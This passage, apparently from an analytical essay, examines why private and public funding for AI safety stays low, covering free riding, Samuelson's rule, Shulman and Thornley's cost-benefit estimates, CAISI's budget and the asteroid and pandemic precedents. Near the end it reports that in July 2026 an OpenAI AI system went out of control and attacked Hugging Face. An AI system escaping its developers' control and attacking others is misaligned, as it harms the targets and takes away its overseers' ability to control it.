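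Clean air is similar. The EPA estimated in 2011 that complying with the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would cost about $65 billion in 2020, and that the benefits would be worth about $2 trillion, mostly because fewer people would die early. No charity has come close to raising $65 billion a year for clean air.

We know Americans want defence because they keep electing governments that tax them for it. For AI safety, we have to check which possible reasons for not giving fit the evidence.

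### Why so few people give

Each explanation for low giving makes a prediction about gifts and another about a tax that everyone would pay:

| Explanation | Gifts | Vote on a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Few, even from people who fear extinction | Yes |
| Not knowing whom to give to | More once there is an easy, trusted way to give | Yes |
| Doubt that the work can succeed | Few, even from people who fear extinction | No |
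| Disbelief in the risk | Mostly from people who believe in it | No |
| Weak demand | Few, even when giving is easy | No |

Disbelief alone can't explain why people give so little. In the September 2026 poll for Politico, 17% of American adults, about 45 million people, said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. If each of them gave $10 a year, they would raise $450 million, four-fifths of what all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Either these people believe it and still don't give, or many of them don't believe it firmly enough to act on it.

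Free riding explains why even rich people who believe in the risk might give nothing. Suppose again that $1 billion of research would cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If a man with a $10 billion fortune gave $100 million, he would lower his own risk by 1 in 100,000. Even if he valued his life at his entire fortune, that protection would be worth only $100,000 to him, a thousandth of his gift, so he would keep his money if he cared only about himself. But the gift would save an expected 80,000 lives, at a lower cost per life than bed nets, so it would be good value to someone who cares about strangers' lives.

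So we should expect altruists to provide nearly all private money for AI safety, however many other people want it. The share that comes from funders linked to effective altruism (72% or 96%) reflects who is willing to pay to protect everyone else, so it is very weak evidence about who wants protection.

Free riding can't explain why AI safety attracts so much less support than other public goods. Americans give around $20 billion a year to charities for the environment and animals, where a donor can free ride just as easily. Several million people around the world joined the climate strikes of September 2019, although no single marcher could expect to change the climate. Some of the difference must come from how well people know the cause, how often someone asks them to help, and how much they care.

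Few organisations ask ordinary people to pay for AI safety, and giving is difficult. Coefficient Giving seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds seek more than $100,000. Macroscopic is not seeking donations, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no formal way to accept them. The main options for a small donor are Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and has not yet published any grants. Someone who wanted to give $50 would have to find one of these two or choose a research group themselves, probably without knowing how to tell a good one from a bad one.

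Easier ways to donate might not be enough, however. Longview's fund was open to everyone but had only 2,171 donors. It advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, which few people outside effective altruism read, so we can't infer from its low donor count how the public would respond to a television appeal.

People may also doubt that their money would help, and large funders give them some reason to. Coefficient Giving writes that staff time limits its impact more than anything else does, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Smaller projects do run short of money, though. In a $1 million round that closed in July 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 projects received a grant. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round, and funding 58 more at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million.

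This doubt takes two forms. People who think their own $50 is too little to matter may still vote for a tax that collects $50 from everybody, while people who think no amount of research can make AI safe will refuse to donate or to support the tax. American survey participants thought governments were far more able than typical citizens to reduce the risk of extinction, so doubt about one's own influence is probably more common. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that tries to interest the public in AI risk, told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad.

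Weak demand fits the small protests, the low rank that voters give AI among other issues, and the general pattern of people saying they fear extinction but doing nothing about it. But it does not explain the behaviour of those who care most. In The Argument's survey, about 2% of registered voters, or more than 3 million Americans, both named AI as one of their top two issues and thought extinction from AI was likely. If a tenth of them gave $100 a year, they would raise over $30 million, more than four times the $7 million that small donors could have given through the funds counted above.

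This group's low giving probably has more to do with free riding, doubt and the lack of an easy way to give than with weak demand. Weak demand remains a plausible explanation for the much larger number of people who tell pollsters that they see a serious risk but rarely think about it. Their support for safety standards does not rule it out, because they expect companies to pay the cost.

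## How much should governments spend on the public's behalf?

People's willingness to pay even small amounts for AI safety can justify a large government budget, because everyone benefits from the same reduction in risk. If each American adult would pay $10 for a programme, it is worth $2.65 billion to them in total. How much of that sum a government should spend depends on how much each extra dollar lowers the risk.

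### Samuelson's rule

A shopper stops buying bread when another loaf is worth less to her than it costs. But a higher flood wall protects everyone in a river town, so the town should compare its cost with the total that all residents would pay for it. The economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 rule for public goods is that a government should keep providing more until the total that people would pay for a little more equals what that extra amount costs.

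Suppose the river town has built its $20,000 wall and could raise it for $6,000 a foot. The 1,000 residents would pay an average of $8 for the first extra foot, or $8,000 in total, so it is worth building. They would pay an average of only $4 for a second foot, since floods that high are rare. That comes to $4,000, which doesn't cover the cost, so the town should stop after one.

The rule doesn't determine how to divide the bill. If half the residents would pay $16 for the extra foot and the other half nothing, the total is still $8,000, but a $6 tax on everyone makes the second half, 500 people, worse off. Charging people according to how much they want the wall would avoid this, but it would give them a reason to understate it.

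### From $184 to a national budget

In the invented survey on AI safety, adults would pay an average of $184 for a programme that cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Across about 265 million American adults, that comes to $48.8 billion. Experiments suggest that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of between 1.35 and three. Halving the total to allow for this gives $24.4 billion. Even at $3 each, the total would be $795 million, more than all the donors outside governments and AI companies gave for AI safety in 2025.

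The $24.4 billion is the most the programme could cost and still be worth having. It isn't what the government should spend, because the first few billion dollars may buy most of the protection. Suppose the programme comes in three stages, and people value each 1 in 100,000 cut in risk equally:

| Stage | Cost | Cut in risk | Worth to all adults | Worth after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5bn | 6 in 100,000 | $29.3bn | $14.6bn |
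| Second | $5bn | 3 in 100,000 | $14.6bn | $7.3bn |
| Third | $5bn | 1 in 100,000 | $4.9bn | $2.4bn |

Under Samuelson's rule, the best budget is $10 billion, which pays for the first two stages, because the third costs slightly more than it is worth. Comparing only the totals would justify all three stages, which together cost $15 billion and are worth $48.8 billion. Halving people's offers leaves the best budget at $10 billion, but dividing them by three lowers it to $5 billion, because the second stage is then worth only $4.9 billion and costs $5 billion.

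Valuing the last stage requires knowing how much more people would pay to cut the risk by 10 in 100,000 than by 9 in 100,000. Surveys are a poor guide to such small differences because of scope insensitivity.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Governments can use the value of a statistical life instead of surveys, as they do for road safety. Shulman and Thornley applied this method to catastrophes. Both had ties to longtermism. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and their chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). But they aimed to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

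They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate an American's risk of dying in one as follows:

1. Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one is 17%.
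2. If the risk is the same in every decade, 17% over a century is about 1.85% over ten years.
3. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. That makes each person's risk at least 1.03%.
4. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the figure down to roughly 1%.

Next, they list what the US government could do about these risks over ten years:

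| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence | $176.4bn |
| A network that checks rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4bn |
| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn |
| Lower nuclear risk, mainly through diplomacy and arms control | up to $10bn |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10bn |

The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in what we are unsure about. The assumption holds if the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

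That reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefits come later than the costs, so Shulman and Thornley discount them by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still well above $400 billion.

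### Do the sums hold?

The arithmetic is right, apart from a comparison that doesn't affect the result. Shulman and Thornley say the 1% risk is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a road accident, but it is about eight times by their own figure of 41,000 road deaths a year.

One step in the calculation needs more defence. Ord's 10% estimate for AI covers every existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, but the calculation counts all of them as killing at least 5 billion people. If only half would kill that many, an American's risk over the decade is about 0.7% instead of 1%. The $646 billion benefit wouldn't change, because the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a separate assumption.

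Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of their assumptions. If the programme lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate than 0.1, and the government uses its main value of life for 2021 ($11.8 million) and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. By a less generous standard from health care, $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the $50,000 that American analysts have often used, it would be worth half that, less than the cost, though Shulman and Thornley regard the $50,000 figure as arbitrary and out of date.

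A package can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its parts would fail. Pandemic measures account for 94% of this package's itemised cost, but they can be justified without counting the risk of a catastrophe on this scale. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the measures cost.

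AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates but only 3% of the cost. On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% over a decade, so the money would need to remove only about 0.15% of that risk. If the risk is 100 times smaller, the money would need to remove 15% of it, which is much harder to believe.

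Shulman and Thornley think AI safety work might cost $10 billion over ten years, but none of this shows that $10 billion is the right amount. Jones suggests spending at least 1% of GDP, which would be more than $310 billion every year. Under Samuelson's rule, the government should spend another billion whenever doing so would lower the risk by at least 1 in 650,000.

### More than voters would accept

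Longtermists could argue for spending far more. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny reduction in existential risk would justify almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that took this view might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never leave. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Its strict regulations would also delay cures for diseases.

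They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt it and stay in power. The phrase combines two claims, that voters would reject the policy and that it would be wrong to impose it on them. Voters would very likely reject underground colonies. It is less clear that imposing smaller programmes would be wrong, since elected leaders sometimes act ahead of public opinion and people later admire them for it. Longtermists also needn't demand extreme sacrifices. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested 1% of world income as a possible long-term target for spending on existential risk.

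According to Shulman and Thornley, longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would fund the most effective measures and each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation, so the overall risk is 1%. If safer laboratories halved the first chance, the overall risk would fall to 0.5%. An early warning system that halved the second chance would then remove only another 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.5 on its own.

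Their own policy might also be unacceptable to voters. They argue that voters would accept it because cost-benefit analysis rests on what citizens are willing to pay, but they combine the price workers put on small risks with Ord's estimate of the danger. A voter who thinks the danger is a hundredth as large would see a $400 billion programme as a waste of her money.

### Paying for people not yet born

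Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund few refuges, since they do so little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists make up the difference by persuasion. If citizens come to care enough about the far future to pay for refuges, the government should count that willingness to pay as a benefit. At $5 a year for each of 330 million residents, it could spend $1.65 billion a year. (If only adults count, the figure is about $1.3 billion.)

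US agencies have counted payments of this kind. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on disabled people's access to buildings, it noted that even a few pennies from each person who doesn't use a wheelchair would help justify the cost. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that agencies should do this routinely, since people are worse off when the government ignores things they care about.

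But adding concern for others to the total can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a woman would pay $20 for her neighbour's protection. If she cares about his welfare in general, she will also mind the tax he has to pay, which may cancel out the value she places on his protection. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't pay for today's refuges, so nothing cancels. That is a good reply for refuges, but not for a programme that protects people alive now. If part of the $184 reflects concern for fellow taxpayers, the true benefit is lower, which is another reason to halve the $184.

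### Would the money do any good?

Government agencies might not be able to spend billions of dollars on AI safety well. They would compete with AI companies for a small number of researchers, and even Coefficient Giving says it lacks staff more than projects. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 US adults, about two-thirds also doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, 2026).

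This is a reason to increase spending gradually. An agency that wastes half its budget pays twice as much for each reduction in risk, but the first stage of the invented programme would still be worth nearly three times its cost. The third stage wasn't worth its cost even without waste. Agencies could also begin with things that are easier to buy than expertise, such as computing power for outside researchers.

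A more basic objection is that the figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, and regulators usually want better evidence before they approve a programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars. A single honest guess is as likely to be too low as too high, but a government that compares 20 proposals and funds the ones with the most impressive estimates will tend to pick those with estimates that are too optimistic.

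We can partly deal with this by asking how small the effect could be before the spending stops being worthwhile. For $10 billion of AI safety work, that was about 1 in 65,000, which leaves a lot of room for error if the danger is anywhere near as large as Ord thinks. A small programme could also be worth its cost for what the government learns from it. If the first $1 billion showed that nothing worked, the government would avoid wasting the other $9 billion.

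Safety research might even increase the danger. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer also makes it more powerful. Better tools for seeing how a model works inside help people supervise it, but they can also help developers build more capable and riskier systems. Companies can exploit this overlap by describing ordinary product improvements as safety work.

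Suppose a research programme makes AI systems easier to control, which lowers extinction risk by 2 in 10,000. It also makes them more reliable, so companies release powerful systems sooner, which raises the risk by 1 in 10,000. The programme is then worth half of what the first effect alone would suggest. If the second effect were larger than the first, the government should spend nothing on the programme, however much people would pay for safety.

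Governments can reduce this problem by choosing what to fund. Blomquist and colleagues think some work, such as safety tests, monitoring tools, accident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, can be separated fairly cleanly from work on capabilities. Research on making AI systems pursue the right goals is harder to separate, and it may be the most important for preventing extinction. A government that funded only the more separable work would avoid speeding up AI but might leave the main danger unaddressed.

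### Whose estimate of the risk should count?

The size of the budget depends more on who estimates the risk than on anything else. Take a programme that removes a tenth of the risk from AI, and value each life at $10 million. If the risk is 0.01%, the highest figure compatible with Yann LeCun's estimate, the programme is worth up to $100 to each adult and $26.5 billion to all American adults. At the skilled forecasters' 0.38%, it is worth about $1 trillion. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, it is worth $13 trillion, more than the country could pay. (The estimates cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.)

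In 1992 the economist Paul Portney described an imaginary town called Happyville, where everyone believes that a natural substance in the drinking water causes cancer. Each resident would willingly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's best experts all say that it is almost certainly harmless, but the residents don't trust them. Should the town's head of environmental protection order the treatment?

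If the government should give people what they would pay for, it should fund the treatment. It is their money, and the treatment would at least end their fear. But the same $1,000 each might save many lives if the town spent it on safer roads, and the residents would presumably want that if they believed the experts. AI could be like Happyville or the reverse, with experts who see a serious danger and voters who would pay nothing to prevent it.

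US agencies usually rely on experts to estimate the number of deaths, and infer the value of preventing each one from the choices of ordinary workers. This seems the best approach for AI too, since most people have little basis for estimating the risk.

The division works less well for AI than for air pollution, because the experts disagree so much. A government would need some way to combine their estimates. The average of 0.01%, 0.38% and 5% is 1.8%, nearly five times the middle estimate. If the government trusts all three sources equally, it should use the average, which gives the expected number of deaths. But then one very high estimate can largely determine the budget, so the government needs to check who qualifies as an expert. Some experts also have something to gain, because they work for AI companies or depend on grants for safety research.

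In a survey reported by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans said, on average, that 57% of the focus in policy debates should be on science and 42% on the public's values. That is consistent with letting experts estimate the risk and the public decide how much reducing it is worth, but the survey didn't cover whose estimate should prevail when experts and the public disagree.

Even a government with perfect estimates would have to persuade voters. If it taxes people to prevent a danger most of them don't believe in, they can elect someone who will abolish the programme, and safety research that stops after two years may achieve very little.

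### Taxpayers or AI companies?

A general tax charges the people the programme protects. The government could instead charge AI companies, on the principle that whoever creates a danger should pay for it. Charging the companies could also make them more careful.

A levy on AI companies could both raise money and discourage them from taking risks. Suppose a new AI system raises every American's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. Across 330 million people, that is 33 expected deaths, or $330 million if each is valued at $10 million. A company that had to pay $330 million to release the system would release it only if it expected to earn more than that, and would look for cheaper ways to make the system safe. But nobody can measure such a small risk. A simpler levy, for example on revenue or computing power, would raise money but charge careful and careless companies alike.

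Liability makes companies pay after they cause harm, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. But it fails in the worst cases, because no one would be left to sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt any company long before it had compensated the families. Once the harm exceeds what a company owns, the threat of damages stops growing. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and that companies carry insurance.

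Required testing puts the cost on companies without raising any money. Under Samuelson's rule, $2 billion that companies spend on compulsory tests counts as a cost just as $2 billion of tax does, even though it doesn't appear in the government's budget. Companies will also pass some of the cost on to their customers, who may include people who want AI companies to pay. If a $1 billion levy or testing bill fell entirely on 100 million subscribers, each would pay an extra $10 a year.

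Polls show majority support for AI safety standards and testing. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%. Support depended on the wording, and was 59% when the question was about testing the most capable models for national security. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

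Most Americans also want AI companies to be liable. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports that 79% of voters thought companies should definitely or probably be liable when their chatbots give advice that leads to harm. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) found a lower figure, 59% of adults, when the question offered other views on liability. Both questions concern faulty advice, so they provide little evidence of how people would handle the risk of extinction.

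Polls about taxing AI companies have mostly focused on lost jobs. The progressive polling group Data for Progress found that 74% of voters would tax AI companies to fund training for displaced workers, 70% to expand unemployment insurance and 59% to pay everyone a basic income. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, people could choose any number of seven requests to policymakers. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres that would fund a payment to all Americans, but only 39.9% chose it. This suggests that many people who accept such a tax when a pollster proposes it don't especially want it.

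Neither poll shows whether people would want the money to go to safety research. A useful poll would describe the same AI safety programme, at the same total cost, to all respondents, then ask half of them to vote on funding it through a tax on themselves and the other half through a levy on AI companies. Much higher support for the levy would show that many people want the protection but think someone else should pay.

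### Why countries wait for each other

A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little on preventing extinction, for the same reason that a single resident won't build a flood wall that protects the whole town. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so American cost-benefit analysis leaves out most of the people a US programme against extinction would protect.

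Blomquist and colleagues compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries can each fund a $300 billion safety programme that is worth $200 billion to each of them. If both pay, each gets $400 billion of protection for $300 billion. If only one pays, it loses $100 billion and the other gains $200 billion. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays, even though both would gain if both did.

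Rivalry makes this worse, because a government may fear that while it spends on safety, its competitor will spend on more powerful AI. Strict rules in one country can also drive developers to another, and poorer countries may worry that safety requirements will keep them from catching up.

The dilemma disappears if one country gains enough to justify paying for the whole programme. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, their programme is worth $646 billion to the United States and costs $400 billion, so America should fund it even if no other country contributes. A country with a fifth of America's population that valued each life at $2.8 million, roughly Britain's position, would gain only about $52 billion and would not fund it alone.

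Cooperation between countries would make larger programmes worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is too expensive for the United States alone, but if other countries paid $400 billion, America would get $646 billion of protection for $600 billion. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that such agreements are possible. According to Sunstein, American officials had calculated that cutting these chemicals would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, and would benefit it more if other countries joined.

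How much free riding matters depends on the kind of protection a country is buying. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, a single breakthrough is enough, such as a method for proving that an AI system will behave as intended, and one rich country could pay for it and share it. In the second, safety depends on the total of everyone's contributions, as with common safety standards. In the third, the world's safety depends on its most careless developer, just as a disease can spread from whichever country fails to detect it.

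In the last case, more spending at home may achieve almost nothing. If American laboratories are already careful and the main danger comes from a developer abroad, the United States might do best to spend its next billion dollars helping another country's government inspect that developer.

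## Does public concern lead to public funding?

So far, public concern about AI has led to very little public funding. The main US government office for testing advanced AI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, or about 3 cents per resident. Britain spends roughly 30 to 45 times as much per resident, although Britons and Americans hold similar opinions about AI.

### What governments spend now

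The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, which officials said reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. CAISI tests new models for dangerous abilities, but companies don't have to act on what it finds. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million for 2026, the same as in the two years before.

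Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which implies just under $60 million a year. The institute has given a figure of £66 million, or close to $90 million, on its website. The two figures may refer to different years or costs.

| Programme | Money | Per resident per year |
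|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $60m to $90m a year | $0.87 to $1.30 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | $0.17 |
| All AI work at NIST | $56m in fiscal 2026 | $0.16 |
| CAISI alone | $10m in fiscal 2026 | $0.03 |
| EU AI Office, outside help with testing | about €9m, tendered in 2025 | $0.02, once |

The $56 million figure comes from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing. The money presumably pays for a lot of standards work that has little to do with extinction. The Canadian figure comes from Canada's 2024 budget, which set aside C$2 billion for computing power in the same package. The EU figure covers only a contract for technical help with assessing dangers such as loss of control, and the European Commission pays the AI Office's staff separately. Australia committed A$29.9 million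 in late 2025 to set up its own institute.

These totals are incomplete. Britain's research agency ARIA, for example, has a £59 million programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, and military laboratories fund some relevant work. But CAISI's budget is tiny by any standard based on cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over ten years would be 100 times CAISI's annual budget each year, and private donors gave more than 50 times that budget in 2025.

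Differences in public opinion can't explain why Britain spends so much more than the United States. In September 2026, about half of the people in each country wanted a pause, and few Britons name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. British ministers announced the first £100 million for the institute's predecessor in April 2023, a month before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They were listening to scientists and advisers and hoped to make Britain a leader in the field. A British government with a majority can also fund what it likes, whereas an American president needs Congress to approve the money.

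### From an opinion to a budget line

Suppose a nurse in Ohio would happily pay a dollar a year for better testing of AI. Several things have to happen before her dollar reaches CAISI:

1. Enough people like her bring the subject up with politicians, without a pollster's prompt.
2. Congress authorises the work, by passing a law that permits an agency to do it and sets a limit on the cost.
3. The president proposes a sum in the annual budget request.
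4. Committees in both chambers put a sum in an appropriations bill, both chambers pass it, and the president signs it. Only this step provides any money.
5. The agency hires people who can do the work, and other officials act on what they find.

CAISI has so far operated without a law establishing it, so a new administration could easily change or close it.

Most public demand for AI safety probably never becomes pressure for funding, because few people consider the issue a top priority. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% name technology.

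When public concern doesn't lead to policy, a common explanation is that companies are organised and the public is not. The political scientist James Q. Wilson set this out in 1980. Suppose a testing rule would cost one AI company $200 million a year and be worth $5 a year to each of 265 million adults, or about $1.3 billion in total. The company would have good reason to spend $1 million on lobbyists to stop the rule, but few people would take a day off work to defend a $5 benefit.

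This explanation works better for rules than for budgets. Raising CAISI's funding by $90 million would cost the average adult 34 cents in tax and AI companies almost nothing. Some of the industry supports an increase, and a software trade association joined safety groups in April 2026 in asking the House for more. But no group badly wants the extra money. Local projects do have such groups behind them. Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 spending bill that funds NIST also contained over $1.7 billion for local projects requested by individual members. That is 170 times CAISI's budget. A college that wants a new laboratory will lobby its senator persistently, and the senator can take public credit when it opens.

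Distrust of government also pushes people towards rules rather than public spending. Someone who thinks federal agencies waste money can still support requiring companies to test their AI models, because the companies would pay for the tests. The two-thirds of Americans who doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately may be reluctant to give an agency more money.

Voters who want more spent on AI safety can't easily tell which party to choose. CAISI's main champion in the House is a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, but Donald Trump has called the warnings about extinction a hoax. In November, Democrats and Republicans launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Agreement between the parties helps bills pass, but it also means neither party loses votes if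 Congress does nothing.

### How far does policy follow opinion?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They tested how well the wishes of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups predicted whether the government adopted each change within four years. Once they accounted for the wishes of the affluent and the interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted.

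Critics replied that middle-income people usually get what they want anyway, because the affluent mostly want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Omar Bashir pointed out that Gilens and Page's statistical model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it could easily miss some influence.

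The more useful finding for AI, which this dispute does not affect, is that American government is slow to change anything. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43% of the time. So even if AI is a typical issue, the 86% of Americans who support safety standards that might slow AI should expect slightly less than even odds of getting them within four years.

Those odds are for policies in general. Soroka and Wlezien studied budgets and found that spending does respond when the public wants more or less of it, mainly in large and visible areas such as defence and welfare. People also respond to spending, asking for less once they notice it has gone up. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.012% of the $81.1 billion spending bill it would come from in 2027. Hardly any voters know whether CAISI's funding rose or fell last year, so the public can't respond to the change.

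### Asteroids

Asteroid defence is a good comparison because, like AI safety, it protects everyone from a danger that few people think about. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2023 what NASA should do, 60% said monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority, compared with 12% for sending astronauts back to the Moon.

NASA spends its money in nearly the opposite order. It asked for about $277 million for planetary defence in 2025, roughly 1% of its budget. The Senate committee's bill for 2027 gives $8.3 billion of NASA's $24.9 billion to Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The comparison is a little unfair, because telescopes are much cheaper than Moon landings, so someone could think planetary defence matters more and still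 spend far more on Artemis.

Congress has also given NASA asteroid duties without the money to carry them out. In 2005, it told the agency to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. The budget for finding near-Earth objects was $4 million in 2009, and NASA has still found fewer than half of the asteroids in that size range.

The asteroid defence budget did eventually grow. It reached $40 million by 2014 and has grown about sevenfold since. Some of the increase to $40 million came before February 2013, when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. A small group of astronomers wanted asteroid defence, with no mass movement behind them. Nobody opposed it, and the 90% target let the astronomers show Congress exactly how much remained to be done.

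Asteroid defence now gets $277 million, or about 80 cents per American, which is 27 times as much as CAISI's $10 million. Yet Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets, and one in ten from AI. Most of the asteroid money is for smaller objects that could destroy a city, so it isn't a measure of what Americans pay to avoid extinction. But if a determined group of experts can get this much for a danger that voters rarely mention, low salience can't be the whole reason that AI safety gets so much less.

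### Pandemics

The history of pandemic preparedness suggests that an AI accident serious enough to frighten the public may not lead to funding for AI safety, though campaigners sometimes expect it to.

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the federal government gave states over $900 million a year to prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 the grants had shrunk to $675 million. When Covid-19 arrived, Congress approved more than $4 trillion in relief. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and the following spring it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress approved neither, though Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans. The grants to states rose only to about $735 million by 2023, still less than 20 years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation.

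In December 2022, Congress passed a law creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness. In 2025, the Trump administration left the office with almost no staff and cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines.

In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with votes in presidential elections and found a likely reason why public concern can fail to lead to public funding. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Relief payments are easier for voters to notice than damage that preparation prevented.

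The same bias would be worse for extinction, since there would be no relief to reward. It also makes it harder to measure demand by looking at budgets. Families who lost someone to Covid-19 surely wanted to avoid another pandemic, but their representatives didn't fund the plan.

### After the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This raised the question of whether Congress should give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

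In June, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year for it. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. At a hearing on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's disclosure, he said the true need was closer to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports, and said the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more at AI companies.

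On the same day, the U.S. government pledged $5 billion, 500 times CAISI's annual budget, to help scientists use AI (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The administration had already asked for more money for CAISI in April, three months before the disclosure. Its request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's total budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI staff at NIST. The administration justified the increase mainly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", though some of the money would go to finding vulnerabilities and threats to national security in AI systems. The request would therefore fund safety testing, but public fear of extinction had little to do with it.

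The administration has also limited what CAISI can do with its money. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head in April, four days after he started, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Even a much larger budget might not make anyone safer if officials ignore CAISI's tests.

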